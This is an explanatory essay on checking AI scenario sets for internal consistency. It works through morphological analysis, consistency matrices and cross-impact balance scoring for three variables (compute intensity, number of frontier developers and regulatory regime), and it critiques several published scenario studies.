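# Checking AI scenarios for contradictions between compute intensity, number of developers and regulation

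## Three linked assumptions in AI scenarios

A scenario describes a possible future state of some subject, and a scenario set is a group of scenarios that planners use to test a decision against several futures. Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) combine assumptions about how much computation ("compute") the leading methods need, how many developers reach the frontier of capability, and which rules bind those developers. Writers can choose these assumptions separately, but each choice limits the others. For example, a licensing system for large training runs looks hard to sustain if anyone can train a frontier model, so writers who include both in a scenario need to explain how they can coexist.

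### Why sets come from combinations

A scenario belongs in a set if it could happen, however unlikely it is. Johansen makes this the basic criterion in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, a study for Norwegian defence planning, and treats probabilities as optional. This makes consistency very important, because a set that includes improbable scenarios can still be useful, but an impossible scenario wastes the planner's time.

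The best-known way of writing scenarios, which the oil company Shell developed in the 1970s, starts from the forces that drive a system and follows cause and effect to a few stories, usually no more than four. Johansen objects that wars, revolutions and accidents seldom follow from observable trends, so a method that reasons forward from trends tends to leave them out. The alternative is to name the uncertain variables, list the states each could take, form every combination, and remove those whose states contradict each other. Johansen's group did this with four variables (who acts against Norway, for what goal, by what method, with what means). They started with 768 combinations, kept 12, and grouped these into six classes of threat. A combination doesn't explain how it would come about, so somebody still has to work that out.

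A configuration combines one state from each variable. Compute intensity, number of developers and regulation have three states each, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations, which is few enough to check by hand.

### Where the methods come from

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, generalised this method in the 1940s and called it morphology, the study of forms. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes how he applied it to the telescope in 1948. He listed a telescope's attributes and the options for each, then went through the combinations to discard impossible ones and find strange ones that nobody had thought of building. In 1962 he did the same for engines and found 576 theoretically possible kinds of propulsion.

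Russell Rhyne applied the idea to the futures of whole societies in a method called Field Anomaly Relaxation. daemon.be's *Field Anomaly Relaxation*, a practitioner's guide, traces the method to the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. "Relaxation" is an engineering term for repeated filtering, which here removes combinations that do not fit. Rhyne also added a final step that Zwicky had not needed for his work on telescopes, in which the analyst arranges the surviving configurations on a tree whose branches are routes from the present into the future.

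Cross-impact analysis originated separately, in a promotional card game. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Olaf Helmer devised the approach in 1966 and used it in *Future*, a game for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card carried an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to settle whether the event happened, and if it did, the back of the card showed how far to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. Gordon and Hayward turned this into a computer program in 1968, and Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, dates the method from that year. Cross-impact balance, a descendant from 2001, drops the event probabilities, and experts judge only how strongly one state promotes or hinders another.

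### The three variables and their nine states

Johansen says a variable's states should together cover every case and should not overlap. Vague labels such as "concentrated" or "light-touch" meet neither requirement. The tests below are concrete enough to apply to a written scenario or to the real world. A "record" here means a new best result in general capability, and the "frontier" is what the best existing model can do.

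| Variable | State | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Compute intensity | Costly to lead and to copy | Over two years, most records come from training runs with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Two years after a record, matching it still takes more than a tenth of the compute first used. |
| | Costly to lead but cheap to copy | Most records come from runs of that size, but within two years a follower can match a record with a tenth or less of the compute first used. |
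| | Cheap throughout | Over two years, most records come from runs with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. |
| Actor count | One lasting leader | One developer stays at least a year ahead of every other for two years or more. |
| | A few developers | No lasting leader, and at most twenty developers within a year of the frontier. |
| | Many developers | No lasting leader, and more than twenty developers within a year of the frontier. |
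| Regulatory regime | No binding rules | No developer risks a penalty under AI-specific law, whatever it trains or releases. |
| | Rules on use | Developers risk penalties for how they release, apply or document models, but nothing effectively stops them from training at any scale. |
| | Effective compute licensing | Training above a set amount of compute needs prior permission, and developers without it do not manage to train above that amount. |

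The cut-offs are conventions. An analyst can set the cut-off at fifteen developers instead of twenty, as long as it stays the same across the whole set of scenarios.

Effective compute licensing is an outcome, so passing a law is not enough. A licensing statute that developers routinely evade belongs under rules on use. Actor count covers those who train models, so a firm that downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) gains the capability without becoming a frontier developer. Compute intensity has no state in which leading takes little compute but copying takes a lot, because repeating a low-compute run also takes little compute once the method is known.

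### Leading and copying

AI scenarios should state the compute cost of reaching a capability first separately from the cost of reaching it later, because the two can move in opposite directions. Many discussions describe compute only as high or low.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain how AI capabilities can spread while the biggest investor stays ahead. Better chips and algorithms have two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders can advance the frontier while other developers reach its earlier level.

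Recent estimates are consistent with this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements common to all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by factors of up to 8,000, but this upper bound does not show how much less compute it takes to copy last year's best model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on national AI capability, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. According to the same paper, a determined state can always build last year's model.

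*Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that algorithmic progress halves the required compute roughly every eight months. Three halvings in two years would reduce it to an eighth, slightly above the one-tenth threshold in the test for cheap copying. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could bring the requirement down to that threshold, and estimates of algorithmic progress may exclude this effect by design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, excludes distilled models from its main calculation to isolate how compute relates to capability at the frontier.

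A single setting for compute hides how this affects regulation. Suppose a scenario specifies "compute: high" and requires a licence for any run that uses more than a fifth of the compute of today's largest. The combination seems consistent, since few developers can afford such runs and a regulator can find them. But after two years at the rate above, a developer can match today's best model with an eighth of the compute and needs no licence. The rule still covers the leading developers but no longer controls who has today's capabilities. If the licence was meant to keep those capabilities out of certain hands, the scenario contradicts itself. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that efforts to regulate language models have concentrated on access to high-performance compute, so the problem is not hypothetical. They distinguish innovations that pay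 off mainly at large scale from those that save compute at every scale. A compute threshold handles the second kind badly.

Cheaper hardware and better algorithms have different effects under a licensing threshold. Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency in dollars, so their falling costs include the falling price of chips, but the threshold is set in operations. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a run above the threshold, where they still need a licence. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so they can stay below the threshold.

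The "cheap throughout" state is the most speculative of the three. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) makes the case for it, arguing that each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the one before, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets should end up close to the best. Pilz and colleagues allow for the same outcome if performance hits a ceiling, because the leader can then no longer improve by spending more and the others catch up. This convergence would satisfy the test only if small training runs also began to set records. Until they do, it describes a world in which leading is still expensive but brings less and less reward, because others can copy the leader cheaply.

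### Logical, empirical and normative exclusions

An analyst can rule out a pair of states for three kinds of reasons. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives the standard account of them.

A logical contradiction follows from the definitions alone. Ritchey's example comes from Swedish plans for bomb shelters, where building only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. An AI scenario contradicts itself similarly if it has effective compute licensing and also a dozen unlicensed laboratories training above the threshold. Ritchey finds that such cases are usually a small share of the total, and that most of the work is on other cases.

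Empirical inconsistency depends on how the world is. The obvious candidate is effective compute licensing in a world where anyone can train a frontier model on hardware already in private hands. The definitions permit this pair, since inspectors could in principle watch every machine. The case against it rests on experience of what inspectors can do, which can change. Ritchey is careful to write that earthquakes cannot *yet* be prevented. A single judgement of this kind can also remove many scenarios. Johansen's group decided that Russia, the only plausible occupier, lacked the capacity to occupy the whole of Norway, and this removed every scenario of regime change from the set. Anyone who doubted the judgement would have wanted those scenarios back, so it is worth recording why each pair was excluded.

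Normative exclusions remove a pair because people do not want it. Many would find it intolerable for one company to keep a long lead with no binding AI-specific rules, but those two conditions do not contradict each other. Ritchey accepts normative constraints in models built to choose a policy, where analysts can reasonably drop options that are unethical or bad practice. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, told him that they could supply every station with specialised equipment, but that doing so without training the crews would be foolish. He still warns against letting ideology pass for evidence, and *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) asks analysts to label such exclusions clearly. Even labelled exclusions weaken a scenario set meant to prepare people for what may come, because they remove the futures that most need preparation. Johansen allows only logical and empirical exclusions,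 which is the better rule for AI scenarios too.

Older studies are little help in telling the kinds of contradiction apart. Zwicky and Rhyne worked by hand and marked each pair as possible or impossible without recording the type of reason.

### End states and paths

A scenario can without contradiction combine two assumptions that could hold together only briefly. Pilz and colleagues expect that when a new capability first appears, the largest investors may have a full monopoly on it until efficiency gains let others in. For those months, the world has a sole supplier of something that will soon be cheap to copy. The combination becomes a problem when a scenario presents it as settled in its final year, with nothing to undermine it. The test for a lasting leader therefore runs over two years.

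Licensing can go the same way. A government might introduce it while training is expensive, then lose the ability to enforce it some years later as copying gets cheaper. A scenario that describes these events in order is consistent throughout, even though it includes a combination that was bound to fail. Checking a scenario therefore means asking how long the combination has to last for the scenario to work, and what the author expects to happen afterwards.

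The length of such a phase depends on how followers catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that secretly advances on a leader which has paused its own development. Most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion of the leader's knowledge and the rest from its own research, while a shortage of compute slows only the last stretch. In that model, a follower with little compute could close much of the gap quickly and then stay slightly behind for a long time. A scenario with a long but narrow lead is therefore easier to defend than one where the lead stays wide.

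The methods treat paths differently. Duczynski, in *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, applied Rhyne's steps to planning for Australian special operations. The pairwise check cut 14,400 configurations to 403, which he combined into 46 clusters before his group built the tree of transitions. Every configuration on such a tree has already passed the check, so short-lived, unstable combinations never appear on it. Cross-impact balance can include such combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's worked example, five acquaintances influence one another's opinions, and the procedure repeatedly moves each person to the opinion that the others' influence favours most. Starting from an arbitrary mix of opinions, the group goes through five inconsistent configurations, which Weimer-Jehle calls a transient, before it reaches one that no longer changes. The steps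 have no dates, so a planner cannot use them to work out whether a transient lasts a month or a decade.

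## Testing the pairs with a consistency matrix

General morphological analysis looks for contradictions between two states at a time. Johansen follows Zwicky in dividing the work into five steps:

1. State the problem as exactly as possible. Johansen's group asked what Norway's future security challenges are and how to describe them.
2. Break the problem into variables and list the states of each. Johansen suggests settling the two extremes first and then deciding what belongs between them.
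3. Set the variables side by side in a table.
4. Judge every pair of states from different variables, and remove the configurations that contain an impossible pair.
5. Go through what is left and pick the scenarios worth writing up.

For the AI example, the three variables and their nine states complete the first three steps. The fourth step needs a consistency matrix.

### From configurations to pairs

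Judging pairs saves work because pairs multiply more slowly than configurations. Suppose there are N variables, and variable i has vᵢ states. Then:

- configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ, with one factor for each variable
- blocks (pairs of variables) = N(N − 1)/2
- cells (pairs of states) = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over all blocks

Three variables with three states each give 27 configurations. The matrix has three blocks of nine cells, also 27 in total, so checking pairs instead of whole configurations saves the analyst no judgements in this small example. Six variables with four states each give 4,096 configurations but only 240 cells. Ritchey estimates that a few hundred judgements are enough for a field of 100,000 configurations.

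Analysts need to fill in only half of the matrix because, as Ritchey explains in his 2022 article, the judgement has no direction. If a lasting leader is compatible with licensing, then licensing is also compatible with a lasting leader. Analysts can consider cause and effect when judging a pair, but they record only whether the two states can coexist.

For each block, Ritchey first asks whether the two variables constrain each other directly. If they don't, the whole block stays open. If they do, the group grades each pair of values as a good fit, possible but unlikely, or impossible. Only pairs graded impossible remove configurations. He tells groups to write down their reasons during the session, because they soon forget them and because clients will ask about the pairs left open as well as the ones removed.

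The first attempt often fails, which Ritchey considers useful. He calls the matrix a "garbage detector" because it shows which concepts are too vague to judge. For example, "high compute" is too vague to check against "many developers" because the answer depends on whether the compute is used to build leading models or to copy existing ones, which the label doesn't specify.

### The 27 judgements

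The judgements in this table are illustrative and don't come from a published study. "Strained" marks a pair that is possible but needs explaining, and "no" marks a pair to rule out.

| | One lasting leader | A few developers | Many developers | No binding rules | Rules on use | Effective compute licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to lead and to copy | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
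| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheap throughout | **no** | strained | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| One lasting leader | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| A few developers | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Many developers | | | | yes | yes | **no** |

The reasons for the five strikes are as follows.

*Cheap throughout with one lasting leader.* If small training runs set most records, rivals need little money to match or beat them. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep its methods secret for two years while everyone else experimented freely.

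*Cheap to copy with one lasting leader.* Followers can match a record with a tenth of the compute, so the leader has to set new records faster than the others catch up. The definitions allow this, since a copy that arrives after two years does not end a one-year lead. Striking out the pair assumes that copies usually arrive sooner. This decision is open to dispute, because the largest spender can keep setting records while others reach its earlier level.

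Combining *costly to copy* with *many developers* would require more than twenty organisations to each have over a tenth of the record-holder's compute. The pair is struck out on the assumption that they can't all afford it. But compute intensity is measured relative to the largest run, so the objection would disappear if the largest run itself became affordable.

*Cheap throughout* is inconsistent with *effective compute licensing* because inspectors would have to find small runs on privately owned hardware. A higher threshold would be easy to enforce but would miss the developers who matter, so striking out this pair assumes that licensing is meant to cover frontier training.

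Many developers and effective compute licensing could coexist only if the regulator stopped more than twenty frontier developers, and those close behind them, from training without permission. Striking out this pair is also open to dispute, since bank regulators license far more than twenty firms.

All five reasons are empirical, and the definitions alone rule out none of the 27 cells. Anyone who disagrees with a strike can therefore argue about costs and enforcement without redefining the terms.

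The strained cell combines training that stays cheap with only a few frontier developers. Cost doesn't keep other developers out, so the scenario must include another barrier, such as a shortage of skilled researchers.

To help check a finished matrix, Ritchey notes that when both variables run along a scale, impossible pairs tend to gather in opposite corners of the block, leaving a diagonal of ordinary cases open. In the block for compute and developers, the opposite corners are cheap training with one leader and costly copying with many developers, and the diagonal runs from costly training with one leader to cheap training with many developers. Cheap copying with one leader is next to one of the impossible corners, and Ritchey advises groups to discuss such borderline cells to find out where the boundary is.

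He also advises merging two neighbouring states if they get the same judgement in every cell, because separating them doesn't affect the consistency results. "No binding rules" and "rules on use" are such a pair. A planner may still want to keep both, since a company's legal exposure differs a great deal between them.

### Fifteen survivors

Each struck pair occurs in three configurations, so the struck pairs would eliminate 15 configurations if no configuration contained more than one of them. Three configurations contain two struck pairs each, so only 12 are removed and 15 remain.

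| Compute intensity | Actor count | No binding rules | Rules on use | Effective compute licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to lead and to copy | One lasting leader | survives | survives | survives |
| Costly to lead and to copy | A few developers | survives | survives | survives |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | A few developers | survives | survives | survives |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | Many developers | survives | survives | – |
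| Cheap throughout | A few developers | survives | survives | – |
| Cheap throughout | Many developers | survives | survives | – |

Licensing remains in only three configurations, and a lasting leader remains only where copying is costly. If an analyst also ruled out pairing a lasting leader with costly copying, no configuration would include a lasting leader. Ritchey's software prevents this by requiring every state to have at least one compatible state in each of the other variables. If a variable has no compatible state, the group must add one, such as "not relevant".

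Keeping 15 of the 27 configurations, or 56%, looks lenient next to the 1–10% that Ritchey finds in most morphological models. He notes that models of the distant future often keep many more, because it is hard to confidently exclude developments so far ahead. The share is also high because the example has only three variables, so each configuration has three pairs to pass, compared with 15 in a six-variable model. If analysts struck the same share of cells at random in a six-variable model, only about 5% of configurations would survive.

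Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the judgements and checks which excluded scenarios become consistent. Restoring the pair of many developers and effective licensing adds only one configuration, the one with cheap copying. Other cells still exclude the configurations with costly copying and with cheap training throughout. Restoring the pair of cheap copying and one leader adds three, one for each regulatory regime. With both pairs restored, the set has 19 configurations.

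The argument about licensing many developers therefore affects this set less than the one about whether a leader can last when copying is cheap. It may still matter a great deal to a government considering a licensing law, because the one restored configuration describes the world in which that law would have to work.

The licensing cell also illustrates a mistake Ritchey warns about. Two variables can seem incompatible only because each depends on a third. An analyst might rule out licensing with many developers because having many developers implies that training is cheap, and cheap training is hard to police. But that argument is about compute, and the compute cells already account for it. Using it again to strike this pair constrains the model twice and can remove a possible configuration. To justify the strike, the analyst needs an argument that holds even when frontier runs are large,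 for example that a regulator can't keep track of so many developers.

### Contradictions between three assumptions

A configuration can pass every pairwise check and still contradict itself. Consider a scenario with cheap copying, a few developers and effective compute licensing. Each pair is reasonable:

- Cheap copying is compatible with a few developers if most followers lag more than a year behind.
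- A few developers are compatible with licensing, since a regulator can watch a handful of companies.
- Licensing is compatible with cheap copying, because the record-setting runs are still large enough to find.

But if the licence covers only runs above a fifth of today's largest, followers can copy today's best model within two years without a licence. If they take less than a year, they count as frontier developers, and if there are enough of them to push the total above twenty, the scenario no longer has only a few developers. If they take longer, the count stays low and nobody breaks the licensing rule, but the licence no longer limits the spread of today's capabilities.

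The author could fix the scenario by having the regulator lower the threshold every year. The regulator would then have to find more and smaller training runs, until it faced a problem similar to the one that led us to strike out licensing when training is cheap throughout. This is a reasonable story, but the author has to include it in the scenario.

If the analyst removes this configuration, 14 remain, and none of them combines cheap copying with effective licensing. Other pairs had already ruled out the versions with one leader and with many developers, leaving only the version with a few developers. The matrix still has a "yes" in the cell for cheap copying and effective licensing, so someone who reads only the matrix would think the combination was possible.

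With three variables, the remedy is to read the 15 surviving configurations one by one, but this is hard with larger models. In his bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, Kempf (2015) points out that pairwise checking assumes most inconsistent configurations contain an inconsistent pair, and he proposes checking selected triples as well. His example, a holiday with six variables including duration, transport and cost, has 16,200 configurations, 397 pairs and 2,685 triples, so checking every triple would take almost seven times as many judgements as checking every pair. A sensible place to start is wherever the scenario's author uses one assumption to explain another, for example by attributing a low number of developers to licensing.

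### A model too large to judge by hand

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) applied morphological analysis to AI on a much larger scale. Their model has 14 dimensions, including the speed of progress, how widely AI spreads, who develops it first and how strong international governance becomes. Each dimension has three or four states, which they call conditions, giving 15,116,544 combinations.

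The paper gives the number of conditions as 47, but its multiplication uses four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three each, for a total of 46. The appendix also defines 46 conditions across the 14 dimensions, plus three "superintelligence scenarios" outside those dimensions.

The model's 46 conditions form 981 pairs across dimensions, which would take a group about 33 hours to check at two minutes a pair. The group would also have to rule out pairs sparingly. Ruling out the same share as in the 27-cell example, at random, would leave about one configuration in 120 million, and the model has only 15 million.

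Kilian and colleagues replaced the group discussion with a survey. They approached AI companies, universities, risk analysts and online forums on AI safety, and received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Respondents found the impact questions harder, which may explain why fewer of those surveys were completed. Ratings from people who reported only basic knowledge varied more widely around the average than those from more experienced respondents.

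On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents gave the highest impact ratings to a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or less (88), an AI arms race (86) and AI systems that seek influence (84). They gave the highest likelihood rating to advanced AI first appearing in the United States or Europe (78). For how AI spreads, they rated the likelihood of a few leading companies in several countries at 66, wide availability through open-source networks at 49 and a single laboratory or government programme at 38. They rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 45, which Kilian and colleagues interpret as declining belief in the older idea that one system would suddenly pull ahead.

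These results are useful for showing what people in the field expected in 2022. But Kilian and colleagues asked respondents to rate each condition on its own and left the dependencies for later. They then scored each pair by averaging the two separate ratings, so nobody judged whether the two conditions go together. For example, human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff, in which states and companies race for an advantage, had 55, so the pair received 53.

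The paper describes a consistency assessment that removes inconsistent pairs, but its example is a condition paired with itself. It reports 1,120 pairs after this step, more than the 981 that the 14 dimensions can form. If the three superintelligence scenarios count as a fifteenth dimension, 1,119 pairs are possible, so the assessment seems to have removed almost nothing.

An algorithm then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores, and Kilian and colleagues wrote four scenarios from these groups. One scenario, about networks of interacting AI systems, describes the spread of AI as "distributed" and soon afterwards gives multipolar diffusion a key role. In the survey, decentralised and multipolar diffusion are separate conditions, so a group working through a matrix would probably have asked which one applied.

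### Why averages don't test compatibility

The likelihood of two states, taken separately, says little about the likelihood of both together. Suppose each has a probability of 60%. Out of 100 possible futures, 60 contain state A and 40 don't. State B also occurs in 60 futures, and at most 40 of those can lie outside A, so at least 20 must contain both. At the other extreme, A and B occur in exactly the same 60 futures. The joint probability can therefore be anything from 20% to 60%. In general, for states with probabilities p and q:

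max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

If two states are each rated 60%, their average is also 60%, which is the correct joint probability only if neither state ever occurs without the other. The highest joint probability that two ratings allow is the smaller rating, and the pair's score, as an average, is never below that. For human-level AI and competitive takeoff, the ratings allow a joint probability between 6% and 51%, but the average is 53%.

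The lower bound is also a check on the ratings. Two states that exclude each other can't both have a probability of 60%, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. The three ratings for how AI spreads add up to 153, which is impossible if they are probabilities of alternatives. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that not all their dimensions are mutually exclusive and that this worried some participants.

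Averaging hides the contradictions that a consistency matrix is meant to find. One pair in the survey is much like many developers with effective licensing. It consists of powerful AI that spreads through open-source networks and needs few resources (49), and strong international governance with inspections like those for nuclear material (43). Their average is 46 whether they support each other or can never coexist, but if they can never coexist, the correct figure is zero.

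If the ratings are read as rough ranks on a scale from a risk-management toolkit, not as probabilities, the total of 153 would be acceptable. The average would still contain no information about the pair, because it uses only two separate ratings. The correlations in the paper can't establish whether two conditions could occur in the same world either, because they show only how ratings rise and fall together.

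A survey could have tested compatibility by asking instead whether one condition could hold in a world where another does. If the 79 respondents had judged 25 pairs each, every one of the 981 cells would have received two judgements. The likelihood ratings would then have been a good way to rank the configurations that contained no incompatible pairs.

### Using a language model for the arguments

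Another way to save time is to keep the pairwise judgements but use a language model to help with the reasoning. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used Anthropic's model Claude to write short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. They wanted scenarios for the next thousand years on Earth, to work out what signs of technology astronomers might look for on other planets.

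Their first matrix had three variables. The economy could have scarcity or not, political power could belong to one, a few, all or none, and society could be hierarchical or distributed. This gave 16 combinations and 20 pairs. They scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept those with a 2 or 3. This removed eight pairs, including rule by one with a distributed society, and left three scenarios. No remaining scenario had rule by none.

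Haqq-Misra and colleagues made the final judgements themselves. They report that the model saved significant time but made some errors, which they corrected. The arrangement suits the method quite well, because it produces a written reason for every cell, as Ritchey asks. But a language model can write a plausible argument for or against the consistency of almost any pair, so someone still has to decide which is right.

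On a four-point scale, the choice of cut-off affects which scenarios remain. For a second matrix, on technology, Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept only pairs with a score of 3. This matrix had five variables, 360 combinations and 113 pairs. They struck 50 of the pairs, which left 11 scenarios. They mention that a smaller set would make the later analysis less burdensome. That is understandable, but it means they could remove a scenario because of a pair they considered moderately consistent and would have kept in the first matrix. Under Johansen's criterion, that a scenario belongs in the set if it could happen, they should have kept those pairs. Analysts who need fewer scenarios can group similar ones afterwards, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues also did, without declaring any inconsistent.

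## Testing whole scenarios with cross-impact balances

The consistency matrix for the AI example left 15 configurations. One of them combines cheap copying, a few developers and effective compute licensing, which are contradictory when all three are taken together. Cross-impact balance (CIB) tests the whole configuration at once. For each variable, the analyst adds up the influence of the states chosen for the other variables on each of its possible states, then checks whether the state in the scenario has the highest total.

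This test is stricter than checking for compatibility, because two assumptions can be compatible even if neither is a reason to expect the other. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, a short Cascade Institute guide for a project on interlocking global crises, describes the combinations that pass the test as mutually supportive.

### Scoring the influences

Experts score how strongly each state of a variable promotes or hinders each state of every other variable, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. *Exploring “big picture” scenarios for resilience in social–ecological systems*, a study of the Red River Basin, uses 0 for no direct influence, 1 for a weak influence, 2 for moderate and 3 for strong.

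The analyst scores the effect of licensing on the number of developers separately from the reverse effect, so the AI example needs 54 scores, compared with 27 judgements in the consistency matrix. The scores cover only direct influences. If cheap training hampered licensing only by increasing the number of developers, the analyst would score those two steps and leave the direct effect at zero.

Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another variable sum to zero, because promoting one outcome also inhibits its alternatives.

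A formal method is useful because scenarios can involve many influences between variables. Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, points out that ten variables have 90 possible influences on one another, of which about half usually matter. Psychological experiments suggest that people can reliably keep track of about seven interacting items, and probably fewer. The AI example has only six influences, so readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

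The scores below are illustrative and don't come from a published study or an expert panel. Each group of three numbers follows the order of states in the column heading.

| Chosen state | Effect on compute intensity (costly to lead and to copy, cheap to copy, cheap throughout) | Effect on actor count (one leader, a few, many) | Effect on regulatory regime (no binding rules, rules on use, licensing) |
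|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to lead and to copy | – | +1, +2, −3 | −1, −1, +2 |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | – | −2, +1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 |
| Cheap throughout | – | −3, 0, +3 | +1, +2, −3 |
| One lasting leader | +1, 0, −1 | – | −1, 0, +1 |
| A few developers | 0, 0, 0 | – | 0, 0, 0 |
| Many developers | −2, +1, +1 | – | +1, +1, −2 |
| No binding rules | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Rules on use | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | – |
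| Effective compute licensing | +1, 0, −1 | +1, +1, −2 | – |

The effects of compute mostly follow the reasons given for the matrix. Expensive training keeps the number of developers small and makes large runs easy to find, and cheap training does the opposite. When there are many developers, staff and methods pass between them, which lowers the cost of copying, while a lasting leader can guard what it knows. Licensing keeps some developers out and slows the spread of methods, so it slightly favours costly copying.

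### The consistency rule

Let z be a configuration, zᵢ the state it contains for variable i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) the score of state k of variable i on state l of variable j. The impact score of state l of variable j is the sum of the influences that reach it:

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

The impact scores of all the states of one variable form its impact balance. A configuration is consistent if, for every variable j and every state l of that variable:

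θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l)

A variable's chosen state must score at least as high as every alternative, so a tie passes. If it scores lower, the variable's inconsistency is the gap between that score and the best alternative's. The configuration's inconsistency is the largest of these gaps.

Take a scenario with cheap copying, many developers and effective licensing:

| Variable and chosen state | Influences on it | Impact balance | Inconsistency |
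|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: cheap to copy | Many developers (−2, +1, +1) and licensing (+1, 0, −1) | −1, **+1**, 0 | 0 |
| Actor count: many developers | Cheap copying (−2, +1, +1) and licensing (+1, +1, −2) | −1, +2, **−1** | 3 |
| Regime: effective licensing | Cheap copying (0, +1, −1) and many developers (+1, +1, −2) | +1, +2, **−3** | 5 |

Bold marks the score of the chosen state. Cheap copying passes. Many developers scores −1, while a few developers would score +2. Licensing scores −3, while rules on use would score +2. The larger of these gaps makes the configuration inconsistent by 5. The balance also shows which assumptions conflict with the rest and which alternatives would fit better.

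Repeating the calculation for all 27 configurations gives these inconsistencies:

| Compute intensity | Actor count | No binding rules | Rules on use | Effective compute licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to lead and to copy | One lasting leader | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Costly to lead and to copy | A few developers | 3 | 3 | **0** |
| Costly to lead and to copy | Many developers | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | One lasting leader | 3 | 3 | 3 |
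| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | A few developers | 1 | **0** | 2 |
| Costly to lead but cheap to copy | Many developers | 1 | **0** | 5 |
| Cheap throughout | One lasting leader | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Cheap throughout | A few developers | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Cheap throughout | Many developers | 1 | **0** | 8 |

Four configurations are consistent. Only one includes licensing, along with costly copying and a few developers. Licensing is part of a loop in that configuration, because costly training favours licensing, which in turn helps to keep copying costly. The other three have rules on use. One combines these rules with cheap copying and a few developers, another with cheap copying and many developers, and the third with cheap training throughout and many developers.

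These three pass only because ties are allowed. For example, cheap copying favours a few developers and many developers equally, so both versions pass. In the licensing configuration, every chosen state scores at least one point more than its closest alternative.

### Where an inconsistent scenario leads

Analysts can also revise a scenario's inconsistent states step by step, which Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Under the usual rule, every inconsistent variable moves to its highest-scoring state at the same time. The analyst repeats this step until nothing changes or the configurations start to cycle.

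In the scenario with cheap copying, many developers and licensing, the number of developers drops to a few and rules on use replace licensing. The result is consistent, so succession stops after one step. The route is a little odd, because licensing was part of the reason for the drop but disappeared in the same step. Without licensing, cheap copying favours a few and many developers equally, so nothing restores the larger number.

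Weimer-Jehle describes three other rules, and they don't all agree on this scenario:

- If each variable may move only to a neighbouring state, the outcome is the same, because both moves are one step long.
- If only the most inconsistent variable moves, the regime changes first. The scenario settles with cheap copying, many developers and rules on use.
- If the first inconsistent variable on a list moves, ordered from the fastest to react to the slowest, the outcome depends on the order. With compute first, developers second and the regime last, licensing first reduces the field to a few developers and then makes copying costly. The scenario settles with licensing still in force.

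The rules lead to three different futures from the same starting point and scores. The futures differ in whether a licensing regime collapses before or after it has changed the industry it regulates. The scores don't determine this order, and it is useful to ask whoever writes such a scenario about it.

The choice of rule also matters in a published example of the same size. In *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* (2023), Schweizer, Jamieson-Lane and colleagues studied population, income and education, again with three states each. When all inconsistent variables changed at once, 15 of the 27 configurations led to low population with high income and education, and eight ended in a loop between two inconsistent configurations. Only one stayed at high population with low income and education. When variables changed one at a time in a fixed order, the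 loop disappeared and six configurations ended in that last state.

Schweizer and colleagues warn that succession is a tool for finding consistent scenarios and doesn't necessarily represent how a real system behaves. They also say it makes sense only for variables that can move in both directions. Compute intensity may not be such a variable. A regulator can slow the spread of future methods, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The path on which licensing makes copying costly again is therefore more plausible for capabilities that don't exist yet.

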